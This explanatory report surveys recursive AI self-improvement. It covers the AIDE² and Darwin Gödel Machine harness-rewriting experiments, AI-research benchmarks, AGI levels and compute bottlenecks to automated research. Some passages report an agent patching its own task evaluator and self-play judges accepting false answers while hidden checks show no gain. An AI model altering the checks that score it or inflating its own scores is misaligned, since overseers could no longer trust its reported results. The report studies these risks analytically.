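Weco's production agent was the outer agent throughout the eight-day run, and the rewritten agents never took over the rewriting. The main run was therefore repeated optimisation by a fixed improver, although its product was a research agent.

Srikanth and colleagues then ran a separate swap test, which they call an ignition test. They ran the outer loop six times for 50 steps each, always with version 47 as the agent to improve. The outer agent was version 47 in three runs and the production agent in the other three. Final grades averaged 0.780 with version 47 as the outer agent and 0.782 with the production agent. The runs reached their final range after about 20 steps with version 47 and about 40 with the production agent, but they call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

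| Part of the test | Result for AIDE² |
|---|---|
| Several generations of better research agents | Passed, with gains on unseen tasks |
| Equal budgets | Met |
| Unseen tasks | Met for the research agents, but not in the ignition test, which used the selection tasks |
| Evaluator that the system cannot alter | Not fully met |
| Later improver beats the earlier one | Not shown |

Because of a bug in the evaluator, the scoring program for one selection task marked every test case as failed if any one failed. Version 85 contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues remark that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. That is reassuring about this run, but it also means an agent's code could affect how a task was scored, and some of the last rise in the grade may come from the patch. The four outside benchmarks share no tasks with the selection set,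 so the patch shouldn't affect their results.

The ignition test also doesn't rule out that version 47 is a better improver, since six runs could easily miss a small advantage. Srikanth and colleagues say that a decisive test would cost too much. This is a general problem with the marker, because testing a research agent takes many tasks, but testing an improver takes many complete runs, each of which has to test many research agents.

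### Changing how models learn

A better harness makes better use of an existing model, but producing a better model requires improving training. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has built a system that tries to do this. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes how the system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. The system follows many lines of research at once.

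In June 2026 the company announced the best results to date on three benchmarks:

- **NanoChat:** training a language model within a fixed budget.
- **NanoGPT Speedrun:** training a small language model as fast as possible.
- **SOL-ExecBench:** speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips.

Amazon, which has a $410 million cloud computing agreement with Recursive, says the system beat both a two-year human leaderboard record and a live effort by people and AI working together.

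These results show impressive improvements in the product. All three benchmarks give a quick, clear score, and the models are small, so the methods may not help with the largest models. To pass the improver test, Recursive would have to build the discoveries into its own research system and show that the new system makes further discoveries faster than the old one.

A better learning algorithm can help every later training run, including the one that produces the next research agent, whereas the chip eventually limits how much code can be sped up. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI4AI-Bench* that any compounding of improvements would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and they tested whether agents work on the algorithm at all.

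Chi and colleagues gave agents ten research projects, each with its own kind of learning algorithm. An agent had four hours on one chip to improve the project's code, guided by an approximate score that took little compute. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent never had access to. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect score is 1.

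The mean score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and 124 attempts made the project worse. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250. The gap between these scores and a perfect 1 exaggerates how badly the agents did, because a perfect score is unattainable on some tasks. On one task, it would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty.

In 141 of the 263 submissions where agents changed anything, they left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like training time, model size and numerical settings. In the other 122, they changed what the model learned from or how it learned. Those submissions averaged 0.226, against 0.126 for the rest.

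Part of that gap may exist because stronger models are more willing to change the algorithm. The share of agents that changed it also rose when they were told to reason harder, from 8 per cent at the lowest effort to 64 per cent at the highest, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. The agents of August 2026 could change learning algorithms, sometimes usefully, but by default they mostly didn't. Stronger models have come out since.

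### What the systems modify and who approves the changes

Two surveys from 2026 share the title *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. The one by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) covers 1,250 papers and classifies systems by what they improve and how closed the improvement loop is. A system may improve its behaviour in use (including its harness), its training, its evaluator or the research process. The loop is least closed when a person reviews every change, more closed when an automatic score selects the changes and people audit the results, and fully closed when the system does everything without human review. Nearly all of the papers fall into the middle group.

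The table covers these questions for the systems in this section and for A-Evolve-Training, which is the closest published system to a closed loop, according to the survey.

| System | What it modifies | How changes get approved |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own harness | A fixed benchmark |
| AIDE² | The harness of a research agent | Hidden scores on tasks that people chose |
| Recursive's system | Training methods and chip code | Its own experiments, for a given objective |
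| A-Evolve-Training | The later stages of a model's training | Its own evaluations, over several weeks without a person |

A-Evolve-Training launched training runs for a 30-billion-parameter model, choosing the data and methods and deciding what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth among roughly 4,000. People still set the objective and the range of things the system could try.

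Removing people from the loop does not necessarily make a system more recursive. AIDE² ran for eight days with nobody involved, but its improver, the part that makes the improvements, never changed. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) looked at 45 systems and found that the improver is almost always a fixed program.

In the other survey, Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026) ask separately whether a system gets better at its tasks, whether it keeps earlier abilities and whether its way of producing updates improves. They conclude that systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown reliable acceleration.

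### Why the loops stall

A self-improvement loop needs a reliable score, and the system can make that score unreliable without any deliberate cheating. In one self-play experiment that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while a hidden check showed no gain in accuracy. Judges built on other models accepted the same false answers. In a robotics experiment, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

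Systems can sometimes notice when their internal score rises without a matching gain on an outside measure. A-Evolve-Training found that its internal score was reaching record highs while its results on the outside leaderboard did not change. It then began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign, which it could do only because it had an outside score to compare with.

Even with a sound evaluator, an agent's improvement slows or stops once it has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). Researchers there and at two companies have developed a method in which the evaluator improves along with the agent. But scores from different rounds then no longer measure the same thing, and rising scores may just mean that the evaluator has become more lenient. Some part of the evaluation has to stay fixed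 to rule this out.

Other gains are real but don't transfer. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores agents could see but fell short on the hidden data. A loop without hidden data would have kept them. Chen, Wang and Qu report a similar problem with skills, the written procedures agents save for later use. On one benchmark, skills written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, but skills written by language models made no measurable difference.

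The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² are also limited because neither changes its underlying model. Rewriting the harness can improve a model's results, sometimes greatly. On ALE-Bench, Google's small Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with version 85, while Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting agent on the same budget. But on MLE-Bench, version 85 gave Claude Fable 5 no measurable advantage over the starting agent. A strong model may not need some of the help that a good harness gives a weak one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues accept that the underlying model's abilities limit the Darwin Gödel Machine, and suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training program.

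AI companies replace the underlying model every few months, so the natural swap test for them compares one model with the next. Anthropic's training-code test comes fairly close, because every new Claude gets the same starting code. Its results are good evidence that the later models are better improvers on that task, but they don't show how much the earlier models contributed to the later ones. For AIDE², by contrast, Weco knows exactly which agent produced version 47, but not whether version 47 is a better improver.

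## How many domains the system's abilities cover

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and each better version gave the next a stronger opponent. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, within days it could defeat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. Although this feedback loop made it better at Go, it could not do anything else.

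A loop that improves AI research needs more breadth than that. Research involves programming, statistics, mathematics, reading papers and deciding what to try, but not treating patients or cooking. Superintelligence requires breadth by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets an especially high bar. To count as superintelligent, a system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually any task, even if they spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and be perhaps ten times as fast.

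### Levels of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework called "Levels of AGI", which rates systems on two dimensions. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. The examples in the table come from that paper.

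| Performance | Standard | Narrow system | General system (as of 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
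| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None (this would be superintelligence) |

AlphaFold predicts the structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. It performs at the level of a superintelligence on this task, but Genewein and colleagues don't count it as one because it covers only that task. A program that was superhuman only at speeding up training code would belong in the same category.

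A general system's rating depends on the level it reaches on most tasks, not on its best result. A model that was superhuman at mathematics and average at most other tasks would rate as Competent. If it then became twice as good at AI research, its rating wouldn't change, although its next version might arrive much sooner.

Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system has to pass, though they expect the share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that exceeds humans in 80 per cent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent. For a feedback loop, it matters most whether the missing domains include anything that AI research uses.

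The framework also has only two columns for breadth, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead uses several levels of generality, based on how many tasks an agent masters and how diverse those tasks are. The extra levels are useful for classifying an automated AI researcher. It would be far broader than AlphaFold, but both could fall in Morris and colleagues' narrow column, which includes any clearly scoped set of tasks.

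### The abilities that feed back

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. In their model, better algorithms can improve both, but only gains in narrow capability help find still better algorithms.

The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration therefore stays the same, except that c (how much better algorithms raise capability) and d (how much capability speeds up discovery) now refer to narrow capability alone. With c₁ for the narrow version of c, algorithmic progress accelerates if

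s + d × c₁ > 1

Broad capability doesn't appear in this condition at all. For its growth to accelerate too, the economists need one more term:

s + d × c₁ + x > 1

x describes whether better algorithms are becoming more or less useful for broad capability. If a 1 per cent rise in efficiency makes the next 1 per cent rise 0.3 per cent less effective at raising broad capability, x is −0.3.

With the invented values used earlier (0.2 for s, 0.5 for c₁ and 1.8 for d), the first total is 1.1, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If x is zero, broad capability accelerates with it. If x is −0.3, the second total is 0.8, so broad capability keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year, even though algorithmic progress still accelerates.

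Cunningham and colleagues give a reason x might be negative. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so ordinary scaling could be enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms. The data for other practical abilities may run out before AI becomes superhuman at them. The economists consider a near-term acceleration more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones.

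They also call their clean division a strong simplification. This kind of acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and software, where answers are easy to check. It would affect the economy very unevenly.

### Growth spurts

Breadth matters within AI research too, because a period of rapid growth lasts only until the parts of model development that AI can't improve become the bottleneck.

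Suppose reaching a given level of capability takes 100 units of computing, 50 for pretraining and 50 for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. Suppose also that AI finds better algorithms for reinforcement learning but can't improve pretraining.

| Reduction in the cost of reinforcement learning | Its cost | Total cost | Overall gain from a further 1 per cent improvement in it |
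|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 0.5 per cent |
| 2-fold | 25 | 75 | 0.33 per cent |
| 10-fold | 5 | 55 | 0.09 per cent |
| 100-fold | 0.5 | 50.5 | 0.01 per cent |
| Free | 0 | 50 | None |

Even if reinforcement learning becomes free, the total cost only halves. The last column shows how the feedback loop weakens as reinforcement learning gets cheaper. A 1 per cent improvement in one process raises overall efficiency by 1 per cent times that process's share of the total cost, which shrinks as the process gets cheaper. After a 10-fold reduction in the cost of reinforcement learning, AI may still be finding better algorithms for it just as fast, but they hardly improve the next model.

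A lab could therefore meet the condition for acceleration early in the spurt and fail it later, without its AI getting worse at research. Progress would speed up again if AI learned to improve pretraining. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-day research cycle, but the limit here is computing costs rather than researchers' time, so a lab could face both limits.

AI's first big contributions will probably be in areas where testing an idea takes few resources. Cunningham and colleagues give the examples of running trained models more efficiently and improving the performance of existing ones. They expect less help with new architectures (the basic designs of the networks), which take many resources to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that changing one component does not necessarily improve a system's general research ability.

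*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, measures breadth within AI research as capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform. It separates this from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing on those tasks. To estimate how fast the share grows, it combines the trend in time horizons with the distribution of task lengths. It assumes that this distribution has a Pareto tail, which means that, for long tasks, the share of tasks longer than a given length falls by the same proportion each time that length doubles.

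For example, if 20 per cent of tasks are currently too long for AI and each doubling of its time horizon halves that share, one doubling leaves 10 per cent and a second leaves 5 per cent. The share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. This method probably overstates how many tasks AI can do, because it assumes that AI fails only at tasks that are too long. Agents' weak research judgment suggests that AI also can't do some fairly short tasks.

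### Uneven abilities in 2026

The models that do best overall are not always the best at the work AI research relies on. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164. Much of GPT-6 Astra's overall lead comes from mathematics, where it scored a record 170. A lab that wanted help with its training code might reasonably have picked Claude Fable 5.1 despite its lower overall score.

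These differences are small compared with the gap between computer work and physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12 per cent of real household tasks. Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills for AGI, so robots' failures wouldn't lower a system's rating on their scale.

Abilities are also uneven within computer work, but the weaknesses have changed. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described leading systems as excelling on difficult benchmarks while failing at some basic tasks. In November, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps were no longer mainly simple errors, which made them harder to describe. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and judges that Claude Fable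 5.2 "almost" qualifies. This is one expert user's impression, and the definition leaves out most jobs, because computer work is only one of their many tasks.

Benchmarks probably make AI's abilities look more even across domains than they are. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks often test only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models with a particular benchmark in mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the Levels of AGI framework, finds that existing tests don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack reliable comparisons with people.

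#### What the mathematical results show

AI's most impressive results in 2026 were in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In September, 10,000 agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". Quanta Magazine reports that the proof resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems and has been verified in the computer language Lean.

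In October, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments to try. The hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve the problem also grows exponentially, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that avoids exponential growth. An internal Claude model found the core of the method with no human input, and OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis independently.

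These results show extraordinary depth in a field where a computer can check every step of an answer. By themselves, they are not evidence of superintelligence, because they show little about work that nobody can check this way. They are still somewhat better evidence of breadth than AlphaFold's success, because Claude models, unlike AlphaFold, are not built for a single task.

The proofs also don't demonstrate recursive self-improvement, because a theorem improves a model only if someone uses it to build one. The new algorithms for the logical puzzle are an extreme case. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. It therefore doesn't speed up anything an AI lab runs. The mathematical skill behind the proof could matter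 much more to a lab if the same model can use it to find better ways to train its successor.

### Do gains in AI research spread?

Abilities developed for AI research may spill over into other work, because a research agent has to plan, use a computer, recover from mistakes and write clearly, as people in many other jobs do. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, argued that by the time AI can automate much of research and development, it will already have automated many other jobs that people can do remotely. If they are right, the abilities involved in recursive self-improvement aren't very narrow.

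There are also good reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. AI researchers are expensive, so replacing them can save money even if the AI costs a lot to run. Failed attempts are tolerable in research because the best ideas matter more than the number of bad ones. The work is lightly regulated, and AI companies have years of their own records to train on. But these points mostly concern where companies will use AI first. The first model to automate AI research could still be able to do plenty of other work.

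Spillover could also come from discoveries in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while trying to raise a benchmark score, might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. Suppose a field produces 100 usable results a year. If current methods need 10,000 results to reach expert level, collecting the data would take 100 years. An algorithm that needed only 100 results would have enough after one year, even if the system that invented it knew nothing about the field. Morris and colleagues likewise expect the ability to learn new skills to speed up progress towards higher levels.

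The case against spillover is that such an algorithm may not be found, and without it each field needs its own data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, such as better filtering of training text and better examples for later stages of training. If so, an AI that finds better data for programming does little for medicine until someone collects better medical data. Research agents might also improve at everything benchmarks measure without acquiring abilities that are harder to define, such as "vision" or "taste".

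Researchers disagree about how serious the data shortage would be. In a 2024 study, Anson Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data, which would make data less of a bottleneck. AI could also produce some of the missing data by designing simulated tasks for models to practise on. This is easier for programming than for medicine, because a simulated patient can only be as accurate as what people already know about real patients.

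The evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Success in mathematics fits both positions, because mathematics draws on general reasoning and also has quick, reliable feedback. AIDE²'s gains carried over to weather forecasting, but that task was also scored automatically. General models have become better at many things at once, which looks like spillover, but their developers were also collecting data for many fields.

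Gains seem to spread fairly easily between fields where a computer can score the work. It is much less clear that they spread to fields where results take years. If doctors need five years to see whether a treatment prevents a disease, a better model may choose a better treatment to test and may learn more from each patient, but the results would still take years. An AI lab could go through many generations of models in that time.

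## How many experiments the system can run

Skill and breadth describe a single copy of a system, but a lab can run as many copies as its chips allow. Suppose one in ten of a brilliant researcher's ideas works, compared with one in a hundred of a model's. If the researcher tests two ideas a week and a thousand copies of the model test one each, the researcher averages one success every five weeks and the copies together average ten a week. This assumes that the copies try different ideas and that someone can tell which ones worked.

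Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how many extra copies of a model would match a gain in skill. They multiply the number of copies by a quality factor, and the 2023 study they rely on implies that one more unit on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Compounded over the 16 units between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this makes each copy of the newer model equivalent to between 11 and 120 copies of the older one. The equivalence can't hold for every gap in capability, though. Ho and Whitfill remark in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little.

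### Agents and the chips they use

A lab with 100,000 research chips might use 10,000 of them (its inference compute) to run 5,000 agents and the other 90,000 (its experimental compute) for training runs that test the agents' ideas. If each agent needed half as many chips, the lab could run 10,000 agents without buying more chips, but it couldn't run any more experiments at once. Each agent would then have nine chips for experiments instead of 18.

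The best public figures on numbers of agents come from OpenAI's September 2026 post announcing its automated research intern. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. That is about 25 hours, roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each member of the research staff. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below total human labour. The ratio measures running time, not output, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end counts as a full workday. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used just over $600 of model time a day at list prices, while one in ten used more than $7,000.

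Many more agents could run on the chips that companies are buying. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Epoch AI's older *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates about 7 million for OpenAI's computing power alone. Both figures are capacities, and a lab that ran agents on all its chips would have none left for experiments. The cost of a given level of AI performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed budget buys more agents of a given ability each year.

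Much less is public about how much computing power labs use to run their agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research spending goes to it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports the 100-fold rise in the share of research compute going to internal coding agents, and a roughly 22-fold rise in the company's use of agent tokens (the fragments of text that models process) over the same six months. To rise 100-fold, the share must have started at 1 per cent or less, so running agents took up very little of OpenAI's research compute at the start of 2026. We can't tell from this how large the share has become. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading lab will eventually use 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers and 35 per cent for their experiments.

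The share of OpenAI's research compute that went to experiments in 2024 is usually put at about 90 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on computing for research and development that year, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, with final runs taking 22.6 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai.

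The other 90 per cent at OpenAI included generating synthetic training data and training models that the company never released, as well as experiments. It is also a share of spending, and experiments' share of the computation is probably smaller because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. OpenAI has much more computing power now. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, it committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, but that includes the cost of serving customers.

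### Ten times the labour on the same chips

If agents multiply a lab's research labour by ten while its experimental compute stays fixed, the speedup in research depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

Let L be research labour and E experimental compute, both set to 1 at the start. Economists often use a Cobb–Douglas formula, which with equal weights is

research output = L^0.5 × E^0.5

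When L rises to 10, output rises to √10, or about 3.2. If the two inputs are poor substitutes, a harmonic mean describes them better:

research output = 2 ÷ (1/L + 1/E)

Output then rises to 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. Even with infinite labour, 1/L falls to zero, so output cannot exceed 2.

Both formulas belong to a family with a constant elasticity of substitution:

research output = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

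The formula gives the harmonic mean when ρ is −1 and approaches Cobb–Douglas as ρ approaches zero. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), measures how readily a lab can replace one input with the other. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps the speed of research.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simple average) | Infinite | 5.5 | 500 | None |
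| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Which of these rows applies depends on what extra researchers can do without extra chips. In the team that suspects its training text is too repetitive, more colleagues could check the code for bugs before a run, design a comparison that needs fewer runs, or notice early that a run is hopeless. This saves computing power, so labour replaces chips. But if every new idea needs its own long training run, most of the extra colleagues will only add ideas to the queue.

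Whitfill and Wu worked out what each case means for an intelligence explosion once AI does all the research. If σ is above 1, chips eventually stop mattering, and progress accelerates if the return to research, r, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, progress accelerates if r multiplied by the weight of labour in the formula is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually reaches a ceiling. Progress then accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one so much easier that even a fixed human staff would produce an explosion, a condition Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

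The middle case is less favourable than the table suggests. Ho and Whitfill put the weight of computing at about two thirds, based on its likely share of research spending. That leaves a third for labour and cuts their central estimates of r from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Under a Cobb–Douglas formula with those weights, adding labour could speed up research without limit, but the feedback loop would still fizzle out.

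### Two estimates from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 of how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If labour and computing are good substitutes, a lab should spend a larger share of its budget on computing as it gets cheaper. The labs did so, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

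Whitfill and Wu then replaced experimental compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning tests close in size to the lab's largest training run. If a lab's research compute grows tenfold but its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, the lab can't run any more of these experiments than before. On this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate for σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

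With equal weights, ten times the labour would raise output 4.6 times if σ is 2.58, and not at all if σ is zero.

It is hard to say which estimate is better. The first rests on better data, but if its model were right, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. Neither model has good figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year, but Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research computing as on final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed a lot, the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong", because it in effect rests on the assumption that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues, a team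 that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Getting more out of each chip

Estimates from other industries imply strong bottlenecks. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports estimates of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would limit AI research to a maximum speed of between 2 and 100 times today's. An estimate for US manufacturing implies a limit of about six times. But these estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and automated research could multiply labour by thousands. They also reflect changes only in the number of workers, whereas automated researchers could become smarter and faster too.

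Small experiments are one way around a shortage of chips. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict what happens at full size, a lab can run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size test would use. Forethought argues from history that labs must already be doing something like this. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run fell, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the bottleneck. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to extrapolate from small tests doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

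Researchers can also choose their experiments better. If one test in twenty produces something useful and better judgment raises that to one in ten, the same chips yield twice as many discoveries. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times. The sample is small, and the agents of 2026 are still weak at this kind of judgment. The gain is also limited, because a lab that starts with one useful test in twenty can improve at most 20-fold by choosing better.

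The third reply is that better algorithms increase the effective supply of both researchers and experiments. When a better algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the lab can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. If researchers and experiments grow at the same rate, the ceiling disappears and the outcome depends on r again. But the lab probably wants to know what will work in its next, larger model. A full-size test of that model still takes as many chips as the model itself, so better algorithms don't increase the number of full-size tests.

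Forethought concludes that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In the table, those two values give similar results when labour rises tenfold, but when it rises a thousandfold the result is 10 at −0.2 and 32 at 0. If Forethought is right, a bottleneck would do little to prevent an acceleration from starting but could stop it later. Forethought tentatively gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published more than a year later, still leaves experimental bottlenecks to future research.

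### Improvements that appear only at full scale

All of this helps less if small tests miss the most important improvements. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were unsure how far many small experiments could replace large ones, and noted that some new algorithms work only at large scales.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others that supports this worry. It estimates that pretraining efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over three years, those rates compound to about 3.4-fold for small models and 16-fold for the largest ones. A lab that judged new methods only by their effect on small models would have missed most of the benefit.

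In an extreme version of this, better algorithms help only up to the point where the lab has the training compute to use them. Cunningham and colleagues write it as

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the lab gets more chips.

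They also suggest a more optimistic reading of the same evidence. Labs knew that their training runs would keep growing, so they had reason to look for algorithms that suit large runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for and find other algorithms. Ho and Whitfill propose testing how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones, but this can require a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

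### Why a million agents may not be a million times as fast

More chips for experiments would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only so much research can usefully happen in parallel at any given time.

The number of experiments the system can run is limited partly because some depend on the results of earlier ones. If a project needs five successive rounds of three days each, it takes 15 days however many agents work on it. In principle, a lab could avoid the wait by starting all possible follow-ups at once, but with ten options in each round, five rounds make 100,000 combinations.

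The remaining factor is coordination. A million agents are useful only if they come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and fit their work together. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so they may try the same things. Trammell thinks one Einstein working with one Bohr might have developed quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins. But AI agents have some advantages over people in coordinating, because new copies need no training period and can share code and experiment logs directly.

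In Trammell's model, effective research input is the smaller of the raw input and the amount that current tools can coordinate. Better tools, such as Anthropic's software for teams of agents, raise this limit. Automated research could lead to an explosion if the tools improve fast enough. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate only once. Nobody has good estimates of how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

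### Thresholds in chips or experiments

An advantage of a threshold for computing power is that a lab can count its chips, which it needs both to run agents and to test ideas. Regulators have mostly considered thresholds for the computing used to train a single model. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above one such threshold, 10²⁶ operations, will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make the threshold difficult to use. For recursive self-improvement, a more basic problem is that the threshold covers only the final training run, which accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

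A threshold for experimental compute would cover much of the rest, but it would have to apply to the whole lab. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 per cent for other models. The increase made up for about 85 per cent of the decrease. These figures imply the total fell by only about 2 per cent. A limit on experiments with the most capable model might therefore mostly change which models a lab experiments on.

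Counting experiments is no better unless the count reflects their size. A lab can replace one large run with a thousand small ones, and whether it learns more or less depends on how well small runs predict large ones. Any fixed threshold also becomes less strict over time, because labs can do more with the same chips as algorithms improve. Nor does it measure skill, so a lab with good judgment could stay below the threshold and make more progress than one that uses ten times the computing power to test bad ideas.

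The number of agents is most informative when considered alongside experimental compute and the rate of discovery. If a lab's agents increase tenfold while its experimental compute stays the same and its algorithms improve no faster, the lab has probably hit a bottleneck. If they instead improve three times as fast, labour is substituting for compute about as well as the equal-weight Cobb–Douglas formula predicts.

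## Whether AI progress has measurably sped up

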